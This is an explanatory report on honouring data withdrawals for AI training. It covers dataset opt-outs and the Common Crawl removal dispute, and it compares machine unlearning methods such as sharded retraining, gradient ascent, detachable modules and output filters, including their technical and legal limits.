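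Removing decoy accounts as well would better hide who had opted out. When BigCode removed the repositories of 91 owners from the second generation of the dataset, it could also have removed those of 910 others, chosen at random among accounts of similar size. Anyone guessing that a particular missing account had opted out would then have had a one in eleven chance of being right. The decoys would have taken out about 15,600 of the dataset's 104 million repositories, or 0.015 percent. They have to be whole accounts, because a programmer whose seventeen repositories all disappear at once is easy to spot among scattered single removals. BigCode would also have had to take requests privately, since anyone can read the ones filed on GitHub.

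Deletion lists are harder to disguise, because the people who must act on them hold the old version and can look up every entry. The builder can leave out the reasons and send the list only to registered users, but by May 2023 people had already downloaded The Stack 50,200 times. Passwords and private details can be dependably protected only by finding and removing them before the first version is released.

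## Published datasets, archives and copies that cannot be recalled

BigCode could write to the people who had registered to download The Stack, but Common Crawl has no one to write to because anyone can copy its archive without registering. Once other people hold copies of a dataset, the chance of honouring a late objection depends partly on whether the builder published the material itself or only links to it.

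### Content or links

Suppose the research group publishes the news site's 2021 articles as text and the freelancer's photograph as a link. Everyone who downloads the dataset has the articles until they choose to delete them, whatever the news site does to its own pages. The photograph stays on a web server, so if its owner takes the file down, nobody can fetch it through the dataset. If the owner only blocks AI crawlers, new users can still follow the link.

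| What happens after release | Dataset with the content | Dataset with links |
|---|---|---|
| The owner deletes the original | No effect | New users get an error, and earlier users keep their copies |
| The owner blocks AI crawlers | No effect | Downloads continue unless the user's software checks for the block |
| Somebody else takes over the address | No effect | New users may get a different picture under the old caption |
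| The builder withdraws the dataset | Existing copies remain | Existing copies of the list remain, and the links in it still work |
| A researcher repeats an experiment | The data are the same | Some of the data have gone |

*How Do Data Owners Say No?*, a November 2025 audit of CommonPool, shows how the link design works in practice. CommonPool has 12.8 billion links to captioned pictures, and people had downloaded it more than two million times by July 2025. The researchers tried to download the pictures in subsets of 12.8 million and 128 million links, and kept those with English captions. In the smaller subset, 9.8 million links still worked and nearly a quarter were dead, though most links probably die through neglect, not because the owner changed their mind.

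They then looked for refusals. They searched captions, camera metadata and the text inside pictures for copyright notices, and estimated that 122 million pictures in the full dataset have one. They also read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supplied the most pictures, and found that about 60 percent of the pictures from those domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping.

For the same domains, they requested robots.txt from 96,436 web addresses and got 81,273 files. Files that named CCBot covered 353,324 pictures, and for 313,920 of these the file barred CCBot from the whole server. (The audit's text describes the 353,000 as robots.txt files, but its table counts pictures.)

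The audit's hypothesis is that the refusals came late, but there is another possible explanation. CCBot visits the page on which a picture appears, while the researchers read the robots.txt of the server that stores the picture, which often belongs to a different company. That server could have blocked CCBot all along, and the link would still have entered the archive. The dates favour the audit's hypothesis, though, because CommonPool came out in 2023 and nearly all the popular sites that Cui and colleagues found naming CCBot in their robots.txt added it after January of that year.

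People who download the pictures seldom run into these blocks. Their software doesn't use the name CCBot or GPTBot, so only the rules for all crawlers apply to it. Of the pictures on servers with such rules, just 3.9 percent were on servers that the rules closed entirely. An owner can therefore block every AI crawler by name and still serve the picture to somebody building an image generator.

Better download tools can close part of this gap. One widely used tool, img2dataset, by default skips any picture sent with a `noai` header, which signals an opt-out from AI use. A freelancer who controlled the server could have added the header in June 2024 and stopped a download in April 2025, unless the person downloading had turned the check off.

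CommonPool also leaves out the address of the page each picture appeared on. Among pictures from the top 50 domains, 27.1 percent came from content delivery networks and 18.6 percent from website hosts, whose terms don't show what the photographer wanted. A user who wanted to honour the news site's block could not tell which pictures came from that site. The audit recommends that builders include the page address, which would take almost no extra effort.

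### The Common Crawl removal dispute

Common Crawl's archive contains the pages themselves, and publishers have spent more than three years trying to have theirs removed. The New York Times requested removal in July 2023. It later told a court that the archive held at least 16 million records from its sites. In November 2023 a spokesperson said the newspaper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied.

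The Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for publishers and other rights holders, made a similar request in July 2024. Rights Alliance's *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses' content* (2024) announced that September that Common Crawl had stopped copying the Danish sites and would review its existing datasets to remove their content. In December, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that about 50 percent of it had been removed. Other publishers were told 50 percent, then 70, then 80.

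On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published Alex Reisner's investigation, *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, which found large numbers of Times and Danish articles still in Common Crawl's archive. PPC Land's summary, *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, reports that the storage system logs when each file last changed, and that no content file appeared to have changed since 2016. If so, Common Crawl had deleted nothing. The Times told Reisner it understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of its articles and was still working on the rest.

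Common Crawl's public search page returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contain Times articles. Reisner found the same false result in several crawls for more than 1,000 other domains, most of them belonging to publishers. At least one publisher had checked the page and concluded that its articles were gone.

Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied lying to publishers and explained that Common Crawl stores pages in WARC files, a standard archive format, which it cannot edit after publication without breaking their integrity. It therefore drops the affected addresses from later crawls and hides them in its public tools and indices. By this account, a "no captures" result reflects how Common Crawl builds the index, not what the archive holds.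 Skrenta had told Reisner, "You can't delete anything from it." He did not explain where the percentages came from. They may have counted hidden addresses, but a publisher who read "removed" in a lawyer's letter had little reason to think so.

Common Crawl's technical reason for not deleting pages is real, but the obstacle is cost. A WARC file holds thousands of pages end to end, and an index records where each one starts. Cutting out one page would shift every later page in the file, and the index would no longer match. Common Crawl could instead overwrite the page with filler of the same length, which would leave the others in place. But a large publisher's articles are scattered across a great many files, and the storage service can replace a file only as a whole. Removing the Times's articles would probably mean rewriting a large part of an archive of many petabytes. That is a fair reason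 for a small non-profit to refuse, and Common Crawl could have given it in 2023.

Hiding pages in the index mostly affects people looking for a single article, who can no longer find it. AI developers usually process whole files without using the index, so they still get everything. The publisher also loses the easiest way to see what the archive still holds. Hiding pages worked much better when the Internet Archive did it at a site's request, because visitors had to go through the Archive's website to read the stored pages.

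Also on 4 November 2025, the Dutch anti-piracy foundation BREIN announced another removal. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reported that Common Crawl had removed over two million news articles from its database. BREIN's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the articles became "inaccessible", which would also be true if they were only hidden in the index. BREIN adds that Common Crawl promised to respect robots.txt from then on, though Common Crawl says it had already done so for more than a decade.

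In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for American publishers, sent Common Crawl a letter titled *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes*. Some members had been waiting more than two and a half years for Common Crawl to remove their content. The Alliance points out that Common Crawl's terms reserve the right to remove any content at any time. It also objects that the terms make users cover Common Crawl's losses from AI uses of the archive, which it reads as inviting such uses. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that 20 publishers were behind the letter, including CNN, NBC and USA Today.

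The Alliance also criticises the Opt-Out Registry, Common Crawl's public list of legal notices. The registry lists owners who asked Common Crawl not to crawl their sites. The Alliance wants it to include an instruction, currently missing, for readers to leave those owners' old pages out of their own datasets.

In June Digital Content Next's lawyers demanded deletion and also alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying, then, after long delays, blamed the cost of technical problems for not doing so (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). The lawyers are considering whether such statements amount to misrepresentation, which would give publishers a claim that doesn't depend on copyright. Skrenta declined to comment on the lawyers' letter. In *Q2 2026 Update*, a message to Common Crawl's mailing list that month, Skrenta (2026)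 promises to keep refining the registry and does not mention deleting archived pages.

Common Crawl added 2.17 billion pages to its archive in September 2026. Any later deletion would also have to cover the copy on Hugging Face.

Even if Common Crawl deleted a publisher's articles completely, the deletion would affect only people who used the archive afterwards. More than 50 datasets derive from Common Crawl, and people have downloaded them tens of millions of times. Rights Alliance counted almost 200,000 downloads of one, C4, in July and August 2024 alone. A publisher who wants to keep old articles out of new models also has to write to the builders of these datasets.

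### DukeMTMC and LAION-5B

Two older cases show what happens to a dataset after its publisher takes it down. In 2014, researchers at Duke University filmed more than 2,000 people on its campus with eight cameras. They published the footage as DukeMTMC, a dataset for developing software that follows a person from one camera to the next. The dataset went offline in June 2019 after public criticism, and Duke found that the researchers had broken the terms of their ethics approval.

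By October 2020 Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University had found at least 135 papers that used Duke's footage and were published after its withdrawal in June 2019. Some of the researchers who wrote them had surely finished their experiments before then, since papers take months to publish. But 116 of the papers used derived datasets that anyone could still download, such as DukeMTMC-reID, a collection of cropped pictures of the same people. Duke didn't control those datasets, and someone who found one online might never have learned that the original had been withdrawn.

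LAION-5B contained only links to images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries linking to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the whole dataset. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists kept by child protection organisations. The case did not involve withdrawn consent, but LAION faced the same practical problem of getting old copies corrected.

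LAION could not publish an ordinary deletion list for LAION-5B, because the list would have led people to the illegal images. Instead, it told holders of the old version to delete any links that were missing from the new one. The new version also left out tens of millions of harmless links, so comparing the two did not reveal which links were illegal. LAION could not check how many holders cleaned their copies, and the withdrawal did not affect CommonPool, which overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both draw on Common Crawl.

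In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported that LAION-5B linked to 170 photographs of Brazilian children. LAION agreed to remove the links but argued that the best protection was for children and their guardians to take the photographs off the internet. Taking them down does prevent future downloads through the dataset, which is the one real advantage of publishing links instead of the images themselves. It does nothing about copies people have already downloaded, and the families could hardly have acted before they knew about the dataset.

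### What HABIT promises

Builders often promise removal without explaining its limits. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a robotics dataset, sets a better example. It contains 164 hours of robots working alongside people, recorded so that robots could learn to hand things over, follow a pointing finger and keep out of the way. A person shares the workspace in each of the 10,563 recordings. The release includes the views from all five cameras, one of which was mounted on the person's head.

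The team commits to removing withdrawn material from the mirrors it controls within fourteen business days and leaving it out of future releases. It says it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The team can do all of this. Fourteen business days is nearly three weeks, though, and others can keep downloading the files in that time. A builder could do better by taking the affected files offline on the day of the request. Blurring the person would be a poor alternative, because the dataset exists to show robots a person. The admission about downloaded copies is most useful to participants who read it before filming, while they can still decline. If Common Crawl had told publishers in 2023 that its old files would stay as they were, the publishers could have gone to the builders of C4 and similar datasets two years sooner.

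### What helps

Gated access lets a dataset builder find the people who hold copies. On Hugging Face, a publisher can require users to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions, and can approve each request by hand. Approved users can still pass the files on, and the gate deters some honest researchers. Deterring them is worth it for recordings of a few identifiable volunteers, but gating achieves much less for web text that anyone can get from Common Crawl.

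A licence that requires users to update their copies, as the terms of The Stack do, obliges them to act on a notice, but only if they accepted the terms. Normally only the builder can enforce this duty, and the person who asked for removal usually has no contract with anyone. A builder also can't always add such a duty to other people's work. CC BY bans extra restrictions, so for the freelancer's photograph the group can only ask users to update.

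Hosting platforms can remove public copies regardless of what their users agreed to. Under US law, a host avoids liability for its users' infringing uploads if, among other conditions, it removes them promptly after a valid notice. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to accept notices about illegal content and to prioritise those from *trusted flaggers*, organisations that a national regulator has approved. BREIN became a trusted flagger in September 2025.

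Reuters' *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset* (2024) reports that in August 2024 the copyright group BREIN took down a dataset containing text from tens of thousands of books, along with news sites and film subtitles. BREIN's director said it was unclear whether AI companies had already used the dataset, or how widely. At least one developer had used it to train a Dutch language model, which BREIN took offline in January 2025.

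A takedown notice has to allege something illegal, so it can't help an owner who regrets granting a valid licence. It is also weak against datasets of links, because the linked picture is usually hosted lawfully on its owner's site. Kneschke's case against LAION, for example, concerned the copy LAION made while checking the picture, not the link it published.

Notices work best when recipients have a reason to obey them. UK Biobank, a British health research project, tells approved researchers which participants have withdrawn, and the researchers must leave those people out of further analyses. It now keeps the data on its own platform, where researchers run analyses without downloading individual records, so the project can remove a person's data for everyone at once. Developers who train large models on their own machines are unlikely to accept that arrangement for web text, but the builder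 of a small, sensitive dataset could insist on it.

Conferences can reduce the demand for withdrawn data. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tells authors in its code of ethics not to use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them. If reviewers also applied that rule to derived datasets, it would cover papers like most of those the Princeton researchers found.

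Common Crawl has no registered users to notify, but it publishes the list of files from which most downloaders start. It could publish a second, machine-readable list alongside it, giving the position of every page that an owner has asked it to remove, and make its own tools skip those pages by default. The old files would not have to change. Developers could still take the pages, but they would have to do so deliberately.

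## Removing withdrawn material from a trained model

If Common Crawl's tools skipped withdrawn pages, that would help only with future models. The developer in the running example trained its model on the news site's articles in April 2025. Removing those articles from the model is much harder than deleting them from a dataset, and researchers still disagree about what would count as success.

### What removal would mean

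Deleting withdrawn articles from the developer's disks doesn't change the model's weights. During training, software shows the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one, so an article's effect mixes with the effects of everything that follows. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) explains that nobody has an efficient way to measure one item's effect on a neural network's weights, so developers can't simply subtract it.

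The usual goal of removal is a model that the developer could have produced without the withdrawn items. Two training runs on the same data give different weights, because software randomly shuffles the text and parallel processors finish in varying order. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore compare distributions, meaning the models a procedure might produce and how likely each one is. Removal succeeds if training with an item and then unlearning it gives the same distribution as training without it from the start.

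Most methods for large models aim lower. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out a common looser version. For every set R of possible models:

```
P(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in R) + δ
```

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, any set of models can be at most about 10.5 percent more likely under one procedure than under the other. Checking this directly for a large language model would take many full training runs, so researchers test the model's behaviour instead.

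Under either definition, the model can keep facts it would have learned from other sources. If the news site and ten other sites reported the mayor's resignation in 2021, a model retrained without the news site would still learn about it from the others, so a method that makes the model deny the resignation has removed too much.

### How much one article leaves behind

A single article among billions usually has little effect on a trained model. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this effect with a *memorisation score*, which is the chance that a model predicts an item correctly after training on it, minus the chance that it does so after training on everything else. If a model correctly completes a sentence from the article in 31 of 100 training runs that included the article and in 30 of 100 that didn't, the score is 0.01. Unusual items score higher because a model can't predict them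 from the rest of the data. A weather forecast in the article would probably score close to zero, while a resident's oddly worded quotation might score higher.

Researchers commonly count a passage as memorised if the model reproduces 50 tokens of it word for word, which is roughly 35 to 40 English words according to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) tested how often a model reproduces ordinary documents. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and had it write the next 256 tokens, ten times per document. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90 percent similar to the original.

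Shi and colleagues extracted 1.6 percent of the documents from a model that had been trained on them for three passes. The figure was 0.1 percent for a model that had not been trained on them, because some openings have only one likely continuation. To check that their method worked, they also ran it on a model trained for 100 passes on a small dataset, and extracted 60 percent of that dataset.

Repetition in training therefore matters a great deal. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports the same pattern with invented documents, which a model reproduced after repeated training. The model completed almost none of the similar documents held back from it. Famous books are the extreme case because the web has many copies of them, far more than of a local news article that one blog copied. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts 5,643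 sequences from *Pride and Prejudice* extractable word for word from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 7,132 if one small edit is allowed.

The developer can test for memorised articles by prompting the model with their opening lines, but a negative result is weak evidence that the model has not memorised them. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models only on the works of Haruki Murakami, then tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. The share of Zadie Smith's *On Beauty* that the models reproduced in short matching runs rose from a baseline of about 5 percent to between 25 and 28 percent. The fine-tuning data did not contain that text, so it must already have been in the weights.

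### Training again without the items

The developer can meet the strict definition by deleting the articles and training again from random weights. Continuing from the old weights, as the Apertus team did for version 1.5, would not meet it, because those weights carry the articles' influence.

Retraining a model without the withdrawn material is expensive, and a training run can last much longer than the month that the GDPR normally allows for answering an erasure request. A developer can instead collect withdrawals and leave all the withdrawn material out of the next model it trains from scratch. This adds almost nothing to the cost if the developer was going to train that model anyway, but the people who withdrew have to wait, possibly for years.

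Retraining also removes only what the developer identifies, so the blog's copy of the article has to go too.

Removing withdrawn material from a trained model can harm people who never asked for removal. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that for some tasks, any removal method judged against perfect retraining lets an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct almost all the training data. The proof concerns specially chosen tasks, not language models in general, but the risk resembles the one with dataset versions, where anyone holding two versions can compare them. It is relevant to developers who replace a public model after a single withdrawal.

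### Sharded training and its arithmetic

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The developer splits the data into *shards*, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions, for example by a vote. Each item affects only the model for its own shard, so withdrawing it requires retraining only that model.

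Suppose the developer assigns items at random to S shards of equal size, and r people each withdraw one item. Each withdrawn item is outside a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/S. If the withdrawals are independent, all r items are outside it with probability (1 − 1/S)^r. The shard therefore needs retraining with probability 1 − (1 − 1/S)^r. This probability is the same for every shard, so it is also the expected share of shards to retrain.

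With 20 shards, the cost rises quickly:

| Withdrawals | Expected share of shards to retrain, handled as one batch | Training needed if the developer handles each withdrawal separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 of a full run |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 of a full run |
| 60 | 95% | 3 full runs |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 full runs |

For example, ten withdrawals leave about 60 percent of the shards untouched (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), so about 40 percent need retraining. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three withdrawals per shard on average.

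A developer could use more shards. If there were 1,000 shards, 100 withdrawals would affect fewer than 10 percent of them. But each model would then learn from a thousandth of the data, and models trained on too little data perform poorly. Even on simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues lost more than five percentage points of accuracy once they went beyond 20 shards.

A developer can also divide each shard of the training data into slices, add the slices one at a time during training, and save a checkpoint before each addition. To remove an item, the developer returns to the checkpoint saved just before its slice was added and retrains from there. For a single withdrawal, this speeds up retraining by a factor of at most 1.5 on average.

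The experiments used 20 shards of 50 slices each. Handling eight withdrawals from a dataset of shopping records was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and handling 18 withdrawals from a set of house-number pictures was 2.45 times faster, with a loss of less than two points of accuracy in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection with a thousand categories, handling 39 withdrawals was only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy, which measures how often the right answer is among the model's top five predictions, fell by 19.45 points.

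The formula assumes that withdrawals arrive at random, but withdrawals from websites don't. If the news site's 100 articles are scattered at random over 20 shards, one request from the site requires as much retraining as 100 separate ones. If the developer keeps each site's pages in one shard, the same request affects only that shard, plus another if the blog's copy is elsewhere. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest putting data from the people most likely to withdraw in small shards, though they warn that this could make the model less fair to those people.

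SISA is a poor fit for large language models. A developer can't apply it to a model that is already trained. If the text were split among twenty models, each would be much weaker than one trained on all of it, and the developer would have to run all twenty to produce each word. Its most useful idea for language models is to decide in advance which weights each source may influence, which limits the damage from a withdrawal.

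### Changing the weights directly

Approximate unlearning starts from the trained model and changes its weights with a short burst of further training. The simplest method is *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the withdrawn text. Most versions also include text that the model should still handle well. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey, give a general formula for the quantity that the software tries to make as small as possible. For gradient ascent it comes to this:

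```
− a × (error on withdrawn text)
+ b × (error on text to keep)
+ c × (distance from the original weights)
```

The developer chooses a, b and c. The first term has a minus sign, so a larger error on the withdrawn text lowers the total. The error has no upper limit, so if b and c are too small, training keeps damaging the model long after the model has lost the passage. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) is meant to avoid this by using a penalty that weakens as the model moves away from the withdrawn text. Other methods train the model on random answers, or scramble its internal representation of the subject.

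To test whether unlearning has worked, researchers need a reference model that has never seen the withdrawn text, and for a real language model that would mean retraining. They usually work around this by fine-tuning an existing model on new text, unlearning part of it, and comparing the result with a copy fine-tuned only on the rest. TOFU, which uses invented authors, and MUSE, which uses news and books, made this approach standard in 2024. The test is useful but easier than removing text from the original training data, because the model has only just learned the text and the researchers know exactly where it came from. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) finds that existing methods also conflict with the original definition of unlearning when the remaining data contain similar items, as news data nearly always do.

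Since then, researchers have tested whether the text stays gone, and often it doesn't.

People who run models on ordinary computers often compress them by rounding the weights to save memory. In 4-bit compression, each weight takes one of only 16 values. Unlearning usually changes a weight very little, so rounding can undo the change. For example, if unlearning moved a weight from 0.312 to 0.318 and the nearest available values were 0.30 and 0.35, both the old and new weights would round to 0.30.

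*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) compares unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B on MUSE before and after compression. Most did worse at 4 bits, but the 8-bit versions stayed close to the uncompressed ones. Gradient ascent seemed to survive compression, but only because it had destroyed the model's general ability along with the withdrawn text. Two newer methods did better in their developers' own tests. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of unlearned material at 8 or 4 bits, with some loss of ability at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a method called MASC still reproduces little of the withdrawn text after 4-bit compression.

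How well removal appears to work also depends on how researchers measure it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tested 150 unlearned models with 20 measures, before and after 4-bit compression. On two common measures of reproduced text, many models scored lower after compression, which suggests that compression had further damaged their recall.

A model that has unlearned withdrawn text can recover it when trained further on different text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, fine-tuned it on GPT-written descriptions of the characters, and got the passage back. In another experiment, training on chemistry questions undid the unlearning of business questions. The paper's explanation is that sentence structure matters more than topic,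 because training on similarly structured sentences pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the withdrawn text.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a related account, in which unlearning makes a model less likely to express knowledge but does not remove it, so the model can easily start expressing it again. This account covers only what a model learned in fine-tuning, not in its original training, so it may not apply to the news site's articles. If it does, the developer's customers could accidentally bring an article back while adapting the model to their own work.

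Real withdrawals arrive one after another, and each round of unlearning does some damage to the model. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the survey, tested this with up to 300 removal requests in sequence. The test used 600 short texts generated with GPT-4o, covering personal information, copyrighted material and harmful content.

The table shows Llama-3-8B after 300 requests. The first two scores compare each model with a reference fine-tuned only on the texts it should keep, where 1 is a perfect match. The last two are the percentages of correct answers on a four-option general-knowledge test and on school maths problems.

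| Method | Match on withdrawn texts | Match on kept texts | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on kept texts | 0.55 | 0.48 | 62.2 | 47.1 |
| NPO | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| NPO, with a constraint on kept texts | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

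Gradient ascent left a model that did no better than guessing. FIT, the researchers' own method, drops parts of a request that repeat earlier requests, uses gentler methods where the text matters more to the model, and changes only the quarter of the layers most involved. FIT kept most of the model's ability, but its match on withdrawn texts fell from 0.90 after 60 requests to 0.73 after 300. On the larger Qwen3-14B, the match after 300 requests was better, at 0.89, but the maths score was 74.3, compared with 84.8 for the reference model.

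A test on three hundred short texts is also small. BigCode removed 22,066 files in one update of The Stack, and a single newspaper can have hundreds of thousands of articles. For models that handle pictures as well as text, *ICU-Bench* (2026) notes that existing tests have mostly covered one-off or small removals, so there is even less evidence on whether the freelancer's photograph could be removed.

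Approximate unlearning makes most sense for a few passages that the developer has shown the model can reproduce. If an article barely affected the model, unlearning it could easily change the model more than training on it did.

### Detachable modules

Shi and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, built FlexOlmo to let contributors withdraw whole datasets without retraining. FlexOlmo is a *mixture of experts*, a model in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of several modules.

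The team first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. For each contributor's dataset, they copied part of that model and trained the copy as a separate module for 50 billion tokens, while keeping the public weights fixed. The fixed model is a common reference that allows separately trained modules to work together. Each contributor also trains one row of numbers for the router, which helps determine when the model uses that module. Withdrawing a contributor's data means removing its module and router row, which leaves every other module unchanged.

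The team added seven modules to the public model, covering news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. The combined model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them at a time. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tests, against 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining separately trained models. In a smaller trial with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A conventional mixture of experts, trained on all the data together, scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. When the team detached the news module, the model wrote worse news stories, but its results on unrelated tests hardly changed.

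Detaching a module removes its data exactly, except that a faint influence could remain in the router if it was tuned with all the modules in place. The team did this as an optional last step for the version that scored 52.4, using public text chosen to resemble the contributors' data. A contributor who wants a strict guarantee should choose the version without that step, which scored 51.3.

For late withdrawals, the size of the modules is a bigger limitation. If the news site's articles were in a news module with those of thousands of other publishers, the developer would have to retrain the module to remove one publisher. That takes 50 billion tokens instead of the more than a trillion needed to start again, but a developer wouldn't do it for every request. Copies of the articles might also be in the public text, although the team used a classifier to filter news out of it. The design suits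 a publisher that supplies its whole archive under a fixed-term contract much better than millions of websites whose pages arrived through Common Crawl.

### Output filters

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check each answer before the user sees it and block text that matches a list of withdrawn material. It can add a passage to the list the day it is withdrawn, at little cost and without harming the model's other abilities.

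A filter does not change a model's weights, so it offers no protection when people download the model and run it without the filter. In the running example, the developer released the model's weights in September 2025, so a filter is useful only on the developer's own service.

A filter that looks for exact matches also misses paraphrases and translations, while a broader one may block a critic who quotes two sentences. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) add in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a company may have to keep the very information it wants to block. For a passage from an article, it could store codes computed from short runs of words. For the resident, it would probably have to keep a list with the resident's name on it, despite the erasure request.

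Software that rewrites answers can be more precise than a simple block. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) describes CURE, which looks up relevant entries in a store of excluded information and uses them to correct the model's response. CURE stayed stable in a test with 20 successive removal requests, while NPO made the model almost unusable after a few. RMU, which changes the model's internal representations, kept about 75 percent of the model's usefulness but still leaked nearly 40 percent of the withdrawn information in response to indirect questions.

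A company should also look for withdrawn material outside the model. Xu and colleagues point out in their survey that a chatbot can hold the same information in a search index, a cache or its memory of earlier conversations. If the news site's article is still in the search index, the chatbot can quote it even after it has been removed from the model's weights. Deleting the article from the index is easy but can be overlooked.

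### Memorising less in the first place

Some choices during training make later removal less urgent. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus with the *goldfish loss*, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation. Those tokens still serve as context, but the model is never trained to predict them.

One model's developers left out one in 50 tokens on average during training. The software chooses them using a code computed from the 50 tokens before each position, so the same passage has the same gaps every time it appears. A model that sees an article a thousand times still has to guess the missing words, whereas with random gaps it would eventually see every word. It often guesses wrong, so its copy tends to drift from the original.

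The method takes little compute, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues found a setting that suppressed word-for-word memorisation without harming the model's other results. However, a model can still guess an easy hidden word such as "the", and it can still learn the facts in the article. Copies that differ every few lines, for instance because websites format them differently, have different gaps, so the model can learn the words hidden in one copy from another. Removing near-duplicates before training would help, but it makes withdrawals harder to trace.

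*Differential privacy* adds noise during training to guarantee mathematically that no single item can change the result by more than a fixed amount. That amount is never zero, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, because a model that no item influenced would learn nothing. Differential privacy therefore doesn't carry out a withdrawal, but it gives the person withdrawing material less reason to worry about waiting for the next model. Shi and colleagues recommend it to FlexOlmo contributors with private data.

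### Does unlearning answer the right legal question?

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that unlearning often can't deliver what the law requires. They distinguish *removal*, which concerns the data that shaped the weights, from *suppression*, which concerns the model's outputs, and say that neither can replace the other.

Removing data from a model doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing similar content. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on Creative Commons pictures, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some people had photographed the character and shared the photos under open licences. A model might also produce a person's phone number after its developer had removed every record of it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like.

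Suppression, which only stops a model from repeating data, may not satisfy a law that requires an organisation to delete the data. Under US copyright law, an output can infringe if it is substantially similar to a protected work, and Bogen and colleagues note that no formula can determine substantial similarity. Whether a copy is fair use depends partly on what somebody does with it, which cannot be determined from the model's weights or by a filter.

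A company can't prove that an artist's work did not cause an infringement just by training a second model without that work and showing that it produces a similar picture. The second model may have learned from other copies of the work, and because training is random, two models can differ even if they had the same data.

Triantafillou and colleagues offer a partial reply, which carries some weight because Triantafillou also co-wrote the earlier paper. They distinguish *untraining*, which removes the effect of particular items, from *unlearning*, which removes a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned about it from other items. Removing Mickey Mouse requires unlearning, because the company wants the model not to draw the character at all. A person who withdraws their data usually needs only untraining. If the news site withdraws its articles, the removal has worked once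 those articles no longer affect the model, even if the model still knows about the mayor's resignation from other newspapers.

This answers much of the objection for ordinary withdrawals, where someone names particular items and wants the developer to stop using them. The practical objection remains, because retraining, detachable modules and sharding are the only methods here that guarantee untraining, and a developer has to plan for the last two before training starts.

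Another reply is that the law seldom requires perfection. Bogen and colleagues themselves ask judges and policymakers to set reasonable expectations for best efforts. They point to a 2019 ruling on the right to be forgotten, in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the information from its storage. A regulator could similarly accept a filter while the developer prepares its next model. That would be easier to justify for a model on the developer's own servers than for one anybody can download.

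*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* proposes checking for consent when somebody uses the model. An agent would compare each request with the conditions that rights holders have set, and would refuse unless they had agreed to that use. Rights holders who changed their minds could see the change take effect at once, since the agent would read the current conditions. But the approach depends on recognising which works a request draws on, and it would not satisfy an owner who objects to the training itself.

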